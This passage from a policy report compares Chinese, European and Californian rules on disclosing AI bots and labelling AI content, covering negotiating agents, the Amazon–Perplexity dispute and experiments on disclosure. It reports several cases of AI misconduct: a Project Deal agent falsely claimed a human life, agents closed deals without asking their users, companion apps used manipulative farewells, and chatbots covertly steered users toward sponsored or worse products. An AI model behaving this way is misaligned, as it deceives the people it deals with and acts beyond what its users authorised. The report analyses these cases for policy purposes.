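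The public also includes people who were not in the conversation. Someone using a famous AI app knows that a machine is answering, but someone who later reads a copied answer may not know that a machine wrote it. This may be why even obvious chatbots carry labels in China. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, gives chatbots as its example of a text service that needs a label.

The provisions don't make clear who the provider is when a shop uses a vendor's chatbot. The shop uses the vendor's service but also provides a service to its own customers. In either role, it would probably break the rule if it covered the vendor's label with a photograph of Megan, because the ban on concealing labels applies to everyone.

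### Visible and hidden labels

The 2022 provisions required a conspicuous label but didn't describe one. The CAC and three other agencies specified the labels in March 2025, in measures translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The measures require an explicit label, which people can see or hear, on content that might mislead. They also require an implicit label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored in the file), including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

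A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, specifies the explicit labels in detail:

- Text carries a phrase such as "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in the middle.
- An image carries the phrase in a corner or along an edge, in letters at least 5 percent as high as its shortest side.
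- A video shows the phrase from its opening frame for at least two seconds.
- A sound recording includes a spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".
- A label on a chat interface stays on the screen, either near the messages or at the top, at the bottom or in the background.

The Morse label is a strange choice for a public warning because few listeners will recognise it. Without a pause in the middle, the same rhythm is also the letter L.

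Online platforms must check what people post. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If the metadata has no such mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must add a notice that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI.

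These duties go further than the platform duties in SB 1001's early drafts, which applied once a user made a report, but they carry the same risk of misidentification. If a platform wrongly labeled genuine flood footage as suspected AI, viewers might ignore a real warning.

People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check the app's labelling materials.

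A provider may supply content without a visible label at a user's request if its terms make clear that the user takes on the labelling duty. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A film-maker could use this option to avoid putting a caption on every shot. A shop might try to use it to get unlabelled chatbot replies, since the duty to declare AI content applies to publishing on a platform, and a private sales chat may not count as publishing. But the shop would probably be a provider itself once its chatbot serves the public.

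### A content label in a conversation

*China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, March 2025) describes a man named Li who asked an AI app for help planning a trip. The answer came with a new notice: "This AI-generated response serves for reference only. Please verify information carefully." That is useful advice about the answer's reliability. The notice doesn't mention who Li is talking to, but this does no harm because he opened an AI app.

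By contrast, if Megan's customer sees "AI-generated" under each message, she may conclude that an employee called Megan uses software to write her replies. The label would be accurate, but the customer would still mistake a bot for a person. A notice under Article 50(1) would correct that mistake.

The two kinds of rule also differ on timing. A label at the end of a recording can still work, since the listener can reconsider what she has heard, but by the end of a phone call she may already have agreed to something. The Chinese standard treats voice customer service as a series of recordings, and allows the label at the beginning or end of "a round of interaction". It doesn't specify whether a round is one question and answer or the whole call. If it is the whole call, a receptionist called by a system like Duplex might not hear the label, four beeps, until the call was about to end. The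 European rule requires notice no later than the first interaction.

A bot can also contradict its label, as Meta's chef character did. Unlike the European guidelines, the Chinese labelling measures and standard don't specifically require a bot to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human.

Other cases have different results because a content rule depends on who wrote the words. The European duty does not cover an AI draft that an employee properly reviews before sending, but the draft is still AI-generated, and the Chinese measures contain no exception for human review. Conversely, when an AI system chooses among sentences that a person wrote in advance, the customer is dealing with a machine that may not have generated any content to label.

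An advantage of content labels is that they can reach people who were never in the conversation. If a provider lets users download AI-made content, the file must include the visible label. An "AI-generated" label at the start of the fake Biden call would have warned the voters who received it. Hidden labels help less with chat because they are stored in a file's metadata, and text pasted into a forum has none.

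IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that China's earlier AI rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on human-like services. The July 2026 rules address those services directly.

### Services that simulate a person

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft would have covered any AI product that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people, which could have included a cheerful customer support bot.

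Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026 and narrowed them to "sustained" emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they don't involve such interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes these uses as outside the rules without mentioning that condition. Under it, the gym could lose the exemption if a member began confiding in Sam, its support bot, every night.

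The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They probably don't cover a company's internal tools or providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

A provider must take effective measures to tell users that they are interacting with AI and not a natural person. There is no reasonable-person test, so an app that advertises itself as an AI companion needs the notice too. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must use a pop-up or something equally noticeable to remind them that AI is generating the conversation.

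Providers must also remind users how long they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists this among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it is a separate sentence that applies to everyone, and Xinhua also describes it as a general requirement. The reminder has to mention the time spent, but not that the companion is a machine. It would reach people whose nightly conversations last at least two hours but end before New York's three-hour reminder.

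The rule on leaving is more useful than either reminder. Providers must offer an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, they must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep her there. This is close to a ban on the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, and unlike the versions in New York and California, it also protects adults. It is less clear which phrases count as asking to leave. "Log off" plainly does, but a companion could treat "I should really get to bed" as small talk and keep talking.

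The measures also restrict how companions treat users during conversations. Providers may not flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. A regulator could find evidence of such a goal in a company's internal targets, but would find it much harder to show that flattery, rather than loneliness, had made a particular user dependent.

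Minors get stricter protection:

- Providers may not offer them virtual partners, virtual relatives or other intimate relationships.
- Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
- Providers must identify minors while protecting their privacy, and move them to a mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality.
- Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

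Users must register and provide information such as their age and an emergency contact. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or facing a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly notify that contact or the user's guardian. This offers someone in crisis more help than a disclosure notice would, but it could also make them less willing to confide in the app, particularly if the contact is part of the problem.

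Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again in other cases, such as when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They send the results to the provincial internet regulator, and app stores must check that the assessment exists.

The fines are small. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and reach up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. New York's second companion law allows almost as much for a single violation. But Chinese authorities can also order a company to suspend new registrations or stop the service, which would cost a large company far more.

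Several companies had withdrawn features by the time the measures took effect on 15 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced similar shutdowns in July. Doubao's stated reason was "product function adjustments", but its shutdown was set for the day the measures took effect. Users had built tutors and role-playing characters with these tools as well as companions, and they protested at losing their chat histories. The measures give users a right to copy such records, but Qwen disabled its human-like characters on 10 July, five days before that right took effect.

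Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures define their main concepts loosely and don't make clear which companies they regulate. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and they want regulators to consider a user's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. That last proposal makes sense, since a depressed 40-year-old may need more protection than a contented 75-year-old. But it would also require companies to collect or infer very sensitive information about all their users.

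### Rumours, fraud and dependence

Social stability was part of the official reasoning from early on. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (2019) explained earlier rules on online audio and video, it warned that people could use deepfakes to endanger national security, damage social stability and violate others' rights. The deep synthesis provisions have similar aims and require providers to maintain systems for preventing telecoms fraud, to correct false information made with their services, and to report it to the authorities.

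Officials gave much the same reasons for the 2025 labels, saying they were meant to combat the misuse of AI and the spread of false information, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese authorities issued AI label guidelines* (2025). For the human-like measures, they emphasised dependence. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. This finding is worrying, but it doesn't show whether chatbots made those children withdraw or whether withdrawn children prefer chatbots. The measures also encourage providers to expand into childcare and company for older people, so the government isn't hostile to the products themselves.

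SB 1001 applies only to bots used to influence a sale or a vote, a limit that none of the Chinese duties has. Chinese regulators face no First Amendment test, so they could adopt a broad duty and give public order as a reason. If a bot posts a false AI-written story about a chemical leak, China requires a label because AI wrote it, even if the operator isn't trying to influence a sale or an election. But the Chinese labelling rules may not cover a simple scripted bot used to deceive shoe buyers, because no AI generated its words.

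### Whom a hidden label can identify

Critics worry that traceable labels also serve censorship. The deep synthesis provisions give grounds for this worry, since they require providers to keep to the "correct political direction", verify users' real identities, review what users type and what the system produces, and report illegal or "negative" information.

Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a video mocking a local official. The video's hidden label contains the app's code and a reference number, but not the user's name. The police could take that number to the provider, which may be able to match the video to an account. Lamo and Calo feared that an American prosecutor would have to unmask a speaker to find out whether a bot law applied, whereas a Chinese provider checks its users' identities before any dispute begins.

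Hidden labels are dangerous in China because they are traceable and combined with identity checks and political controls on content, many of which would remain without the labels. The EU also requires hidden labels, which are not tools of censorship in themselves.

The case for labels as consumer protection is also strong. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes fake videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, complained about traffic and insulted people. The videos got over 120 million views. A visible label would have shown viewers that the words weren't his, and a hidden one could have helped him find the source. Labels could help ordinary fraud victims in the same way, if the fraudster used a compliant app and left the label in place.

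Supporters don't always separate this from public order. Professor Zhang Linghan defended the measures as a response to deepfakes and false information, in an article translated by Geopolitechs whose title includes the phrase "a clean and healthy cyberspace". A visible label would protect Lei's viewers just as well without a reference number. Traceability mainly helps the authorities find whoever made the content, so its value depends on whom they choose to look for.

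### The test conversations in China

Four of the test conversations come out as follows, assuming that a language model writes the bot's words:

- The shoe shop has to label Megan's messages or chat window as AI-generated, even if everything she tells the customer is true.
- Dana needs the same label when she talks a subscriber out of cancelling, but the exit rule for companions doesn't apply to her unless the service involves sustained emotional interaction.
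- The companion's provider must tell the user that she is talking to AI, and the companion may not keep pleading once she has asked to leave.
- The forum bot's operator must declare its posts as AI-generated whatever their subject, although the forum may have trouble detecting a pasted text if he doesn't.

Megan's legal position could change if she gets a face and a voice. *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (Chen Bing, 2026) describes draft rules on "digital virtual humans", which include virtual presenters and customer service avatars. The draft, published in April 2026 and still not final that August, divides responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, users and platforms. It assigns final responsibility to whoever actually controls the avatar, which for Megan would usually be the shop.

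## AI agents that negotiate for people and companies

In the bargaining test conversation, a buyer's AI agent haggles with a seller's AI agent and no human reads the messages, so a required disclosure may inform no one. But the person who sends out an agent often can't know who will answer it. Suppose Carol wants a used car and tells her agent to bargain for one in California. The agent might write to a private seller, a dealership salesman, or the dealership's AI agent. In each case it signs its messages "Carol" and mentions a rival offer of $16,500, which Carol made up.

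### Three readers of the same message

SB 1001 applies to "any person" who uses a bot deceptively, so it restricts consumers as well as shops. It also covers bots that buy or sell. If the private seller reads the message, Carol has hidden that a bot sent it and lied about its content to get a deal, which sounds like a violation.

Carol would still have two reasonable defences. First, the law applies only if she hid the bot's identity for the purpose of deceiving the seller about the content. A fake rival offer is about as believable from an agent as from a person, so she could argue that she didn't hide the bot for that purpose. Second, the law defines a bot as an account whose actions are substantially all automated. If the agent writes through a marketplace account that Carol often uses herself, that account may not qualify.

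Carol would have a third defence if the agent had invented the rival offer without her knowledge. Agents sometimes make things up. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent falsely explained a slow reply by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the role of a human chatting online.

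If a salesman reads the message, SB 1001 protects both him and the dealership, because it counts a corporation as a person. California's later laws don't help either of them, because AB 1609 protects customers, the companion laws protect users, and a dealership selling Carol a car isn't a customer or a user.

If only the dealership's agent reads the message, the dealership is still "another person", but it is unclear whether Carol has misled it. A company normally knows things through the people who work for it, and none of them saw the message. But the dealership may have to honour whatever price its agent accepts, so it seems fair to treat the dealership as having received whatever its agent received.

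The second argument is stronger for the fake offer than for the bot's identity. The fake offer may lower the price even if no human reads it. But if the dealership's software treats people and bots alike, hiding the bot's identity has no effect. A prosecutor would have to prove an intent to deceive about both the offer and the bot's identity.

The law could still apply to the conversation in two cases. Carol may have expected a salesman to read the messages, which would give her the necessary intent even though only software read them. Or a manager may read the exchange the next morning before approving the sale, in which case a person has been fooled.

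### What Europe expects of an agent

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act protects only natural persons, so it doesn't protect a corporation such as a dealership. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems" whose output isn't intended to reach a person. This exclusion would normally cover two companies' agents that settle a price overnight.

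An agent that deals with a person must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The European Commission wants people to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the result. Google's suggested opening for Duplex doesn't name the client, so in Europe it would have a second defect besides the word "assistant".

Article 50(1) itself requires only the first of these disclosures. A provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty that EU lawmakers didn't write, and a court would be free to agree.

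Providers often can't tell in advance whom their agents will deal with. Under the guidelines, a provider in that position should build the agent to disclose itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including one who works for a company. Carol's agent can't tell whether a salesman or a bot is behind the dealership's chat window, so it would have to disclose itself in every such chat. The machine-to-machine exclusion is therefore most useful to companies that have deliberately connected their systems. Elsewhere, agents will end up disclosing themselves to other agents, as Walsh wanted in 2015, because a person might be reading.

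The guidelines also call for an agent to identify itself as AI to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. This applies even when the agent has relied on another AI system's output. This disclosure would remind Carol that she is relying on AI, but the guidelines don't clearly require her agent to tell her that the dealership used AI too.

### Contracts that no human has reviewed

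For more than 25 years, US law has allowed software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

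The model law defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting or responding without a person's review. Both Carol's agent and a simple program that reorders printer paper fit that definition. The two laws don't require either side to disclose that it is using software.

The model law protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 11 tyres when she wanted one. She can undo the order if the agent gave her no chance to correct the mistake and she acts promptly. This protection doesn't cover mistakes by her own agent. In Project Deal, agents closed deals without asking their users, a practice Anthropic says it doesn't recommend. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. In an ordinary sale between strangers, he would probably have had to pay for it.

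### The stronger agent's advantage

Project Deal is the best available test of whether people notice when the other side has a better agent, because it involved real belongings and real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee received $100 to spend and an agent, and the agents bargained with one another on the company's Slack. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

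Anthropic ran three other versions at the same time. In two of the four, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Nobody knew about this difference until the end.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

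The participants didn't notice the difference between the models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. They weren't necessarily mistaken, since they were ranking whole bundles of goods and might have liked the items better, but the similar fairness ratings are hard to explain that way.

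Every participant knew that both sides were using AI, so in effect they had full disclosure, but it didn't help the people with the weaker agent. The participants were employees of an AI company trading cheap things with colleagues, so they may have been unusually trusting. Still, they should have been better placed than most people to suspect that one model might bargain worse than another.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models on simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave the wholesale cost only to the seller's agent and the budget only to the buyer's. The agents could bargain for up to 30 rounds. When a weak model bought from a strong one, the buyer paid up to about 2 percent more than when both sides used the strong model. When a weak model sold to a strong one,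 the seller received between 7 and 14 percent less.

The percentages are based on average payments of well over $1 million, so they mostly reflect expensive property and may not apply to the sale of a phone. The models are also old now, and GPT-3.5, which produced the 14 percent loss, was already outdated in 2025. The study is more useful for its explanation of some of the losses. When a seller's agent asked about the budget, many buyers' agents revealed it, though they had been told not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford.

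A bot notice would not have prevented any of this. Carol needs her agent to keep her budget secret, and that depends on the agent she chose, whoever is on the other side.

### What else the other side might want to know

The salesman who reads Carol's message might ask who is buying, whether the agent can commit her to a price, which model she is using and what she told it to do. Those questions are more useful to him than whether a machine wrote the message.

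A seller needs to know who the buyer is in case something goes wrong and he has to bill or sue them. But buyers often have good reasons to hide their identity while they bargain. A company buying up plots of land may use an intermediary because each owner would ask for more if they knew who wanted the whole street. The law has long tolerated this when the intermediary is human, so people who use AI agents could be at a disadvantage if, as the Commission expects, those agents name their principals. A duty to name the buyer before the contract is final would protect the seller nearly as well.

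Disclosing an agent's authority is easier to justify, because a seller wastes time negotiating if the buyer can reject whatever her agent agrees to. The agent should be able to confirm that it can make a binding deal without revealing how much it may spend. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, revealing the budget led some buyers to overpay.

Knowing the name of an agent's model would help a person less than it might seem, because a model's general reputation can be a poor guide to how well it bargains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a seller bargained over quantity and payment with a buyer who knew more about demand. Changing which company's model acted as the seller shifted the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points, but Alibaba's flagship, though highly capable, was the weakest seller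 against other companies' models.

The evidence on how instructions affect negotiations is mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the division depended more on how patient an agent was told to be than on anything else the researchers varied. These findings may be compatible, because "negotiate hard" mainly changes how an agent talks, whereas patience changes which offers it turns down. Either way, no law could sensibly make Carol reveal her instructions, since a buyer who announces how long she will wait gives up the advantage of waiting.

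Agents can also fail to use an advantage their users have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some agents a strong position, with a good alternative deal and little time pressure, and others a weak one. Sellers' agents mostly opened with extreme prices whether their position was strong or weak, and buyers' agents responded inconsistently to theirs. A user with three other offers might therefore pay as much as a user with none.

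Most of this information would be more useful to the agent's own user than to the other side. Carol could choose better if the company selling her the agent had to publish how it performs against common rivals and how often it reveals or exceeds a user's budget. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the worst model exceeded the buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases.

### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

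The main American lawsuit over an undeclared agent concerns shopping rather than negotiation. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter on 31 October that Perplexity had tried to conceal the agent by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome.

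The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal when the agent was active. Amazon wanted such a string so that it could block the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had "purposely configured" its Comet browser not to identify the agent's activities. Perplexity had already accused Amazon of bullying and trying to block innovation, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon had launched its own AI agents that year, so it had a commercial reason to keep out a rival's agents.

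The lawsuit relied on federal and California computer fraud laws. SB 1001 would have fit the case poorly, because Comet's agent used a real customer's account to place orders the customer wanted, so little of the content was false.

Amazon at first won a March order that temporarily stopped Comet's agent from making purchases in Amazon's store, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August.

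In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. He called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

If a court applied this reasoning to SB 1001, the claim that a bot can be misled on its owner's behalf would be weaker. But Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before the court, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Smith also noted that Amazon could still control entry through its terms of service.

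On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's request to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then shifted its case towards contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant couldn't see passwords or payment details.

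Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The argument is fair for an app that resells meals, but less persuasive for an agent that places an order its user could have placed herself, at the same price and from the same account. In that case, the label mostly helps Amazon identify whom to turn away. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, the federal bill on web crawlers, could make such a label compulsory.

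### Proving whom an agent works for

A user-agent string is weak evidence of what sent it, because software can send a false one. The European Commission suggests that agents should disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and mentions the EU's Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets as possible tools.

The wallets would hold electronic attestations, which are digitally signed statements of whom an agent represents and what it is authorised to do. A trusted issuer would check these facts before signing. The agent would present its attestation to the dealership, whose software would check the signature. If someone had changed the spending authority from €500 to €50,000, the check would fail.

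This would show whether Carol's agent acts for her and can commit her to a purchase, but not whether the rival offer exists. A missing attestation would not show that a message came from a human, since a dishonest operator would leave it out.

### The price of a label

Disclosure can also cost people money. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two of the three had to agree on how to divide 12 points worth money. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Every player was human and none could see their own label, so any difference between players labelled "Human" and those labelled "AI" came from how the others treated them.

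In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, the opening offer averaged 3.3 points for the opponent labelled human and 2.4 for the one labelled AI. Other players also left those labelled AI out of more deals, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

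The gap was almost as large when the researchers told groups that the AI was acting for a human, even though a low offer would then hurt a real person. It was about 15 pence a round, compared with 16 pence when they described the AI as independent. The experiment couldn't rule out a modest benefit from naming the principal, as the Commission expects, but it gives little reason to think that doing so would protect people who use agents from worse offers.

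The game was artificial, and all the players were in the United States. Real agents may also bargain differently from people, and *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to humans. But the experiment was large and measured money, so legislators should take the cost seriously.

Labeling may hurt the people who have the most to gain from an agent. Someone who speaks little English, has a disability that makes typing slow, or hates haggling could get a better deal by using an agent, but lose some of that benefit because the agent is labeled. Unlike Amazon, a private seller usually can't detect an agent himself, so the label may be the only reason he offers less.

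Supporters of disclosure could reply that the seller is entitled to know he is dealing with an AI agent. He may prefer to sell his late father's car to a person he has talked to, and an agent that hides what it is takes that choice away. This is a good argument against letting the agent sign with a human name like Carol or invent a life story. It is weaker against an agent that makes an offer and claims nothing about itself, because the seller can ask.

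A rule for private bargaining could therefore resemble Utah's rule for ordinary businesses, which must answer truthfully when clearly asked whether a customer is dealing with AI but don't have to announce it. Legislators could keep the stricter duty for companies' agents, since a company that bargains with thousands of customers can bear the burden of a label more easily than Carol can.

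## What changes when people are told

A bot notice can change what someone does only if she didn't already know she was dealing with a bot and she cares whether she is. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with sales calls, online shopping and political arguments.

### Whether people can tell unaided

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test close to Turing's own. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, which means they did worse than chance. With only a basic instruction to convince people that it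 was human, they picked the same model 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

The persona accounted for most of the difference in how often bots passed for people. An operator who wants a bot to pass for a person can write a persona in a paragraph of instructions, though those instructions might later help a prosecutor prove intent under SB 1001. Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting bots. A text bot with a good human persona should therefore usually meet the reasonable-person tests in AB 1609 and California's companion chatbot law.

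People recognize a bot much more reliably when nobody has disguised it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent knew they had talked to an AI, even among those who had seen no label.

Voices are harder to judge. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, and mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training doesn't improve people's performance.

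Those experiments used recordings, and bots are easier to recognize in live conversation. None of the voice systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed a Turing test, partly because they were worse than people at understanding speech and keeping up a conversation. Younger judges were better than older ones at spotting the bots, so a spoken notice probably helps older people most.

*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 British adults and found that 62.6 percent had at some point been unsure in everyday life whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Most of the cases they described were commercial, particularly customer service, and few involved fraud. Many customer service conversations aren't sales, so this finding supports a duty like Maine's, which covers consumer dealings in general.

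### Sales calls and shop chats

The best-known experiment on disclosure in sales dates from 2019. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call offering loan renewals from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers were curt with the disclosed bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

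On those figures, a bot that discloses what it is makes about 20 sales for every 100 made by a bot that doesn't. A company that hides its bot keeps the other 80 sales and loses nothing unless somebody enforces a law against it. This is the strongest evidence that a disclosure duty for sales makes companies do something they would otherwise avoid. However, SB 1001 would probably not have covered these calls even in California, because they weren't online and the offer may have been accurate.

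The experiment also found that disclosing the bot later in the call reduced the effect. A company therefore has a reason to disclose as late as the law allows. The European rule does not permit late disclosure, but China's labelling standard for voice services does.

The 80 percent drop in purchases may be smaller today. The 2019 calls were highly structured, and customers who had used AI before reacted less negatively to the disclosure. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, whose voice bot called them to offer jobs. Disclosing the bot at the start of the call made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiment measured purchases and this one measured responses.

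Xu and colleagues also gave the bot interjections and filler words, much as Google's engineers had with Duplex. These raised drivers' response probability by more than 5.6 percent and their stated willingness to accept a job by more than 10.1 percent. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that the benefit was similar with or without disclosure. A company can therefore disclose its bot as required and recover some of the lost business by making the bot sound more human.

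The drivers were deciding whether to take work, so a law that protects only customers would not cover them, even though disclosure clearly affected what they did. A duty tied to the interaction itself, like the European one, would cover them.

The most recent sales trial suggests that a chatbot that discloses it is an AI can now compete with human staff, but the result calls for caution because the trial's author runs the company that makes the bot. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. On 20 sites that already had staffed chat, 11.26 percent of people who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with an employee. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for one with an employee.

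Those figures give a shop much less reason to fear disclosure. The difference from 2019 may be partly because website visitors choose whether to open a chat, whereas a sales call interrupts people. But Tannenbaum's trial had no undisclosed version of Javo, so it can't show how disclosure affects sales. A shop might still sell more by hiding the bot, and if it believes so, it has the same motive to hide it as the lender had.

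None of these experiments concerned a customer who wanted to cancel, dispute a debt or get a refund. If subscribers react as the truck drivers did, more of them will end the chat once they learn that Dana is a bot. Ending the chat would help someone who came to cancel only if they could cancel without Dana.

### Shoppers who know and follow anyway

A chatbot can steer people's purchases even when they know it is a machine. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book that they would receive. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked those books higher, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

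In another version, the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled each one "Sponsored." The share persuaded fell only to 55.5 percent, not a statistically significant change. When the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people, 40.7 percent, but they hardly ever noticed.

Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, a reader who took one may have lost very little. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) removed that ambiguity by offering two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

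These results weaken the case for treating disclosure as the main protection in commerce. A notice can help customers who would rather not deal with a bot, but customers who are happy to take a bot's advice need rules about the advice itself, such as a ban on recommending a product that is plainly worse for them.

### What a label does to an argument

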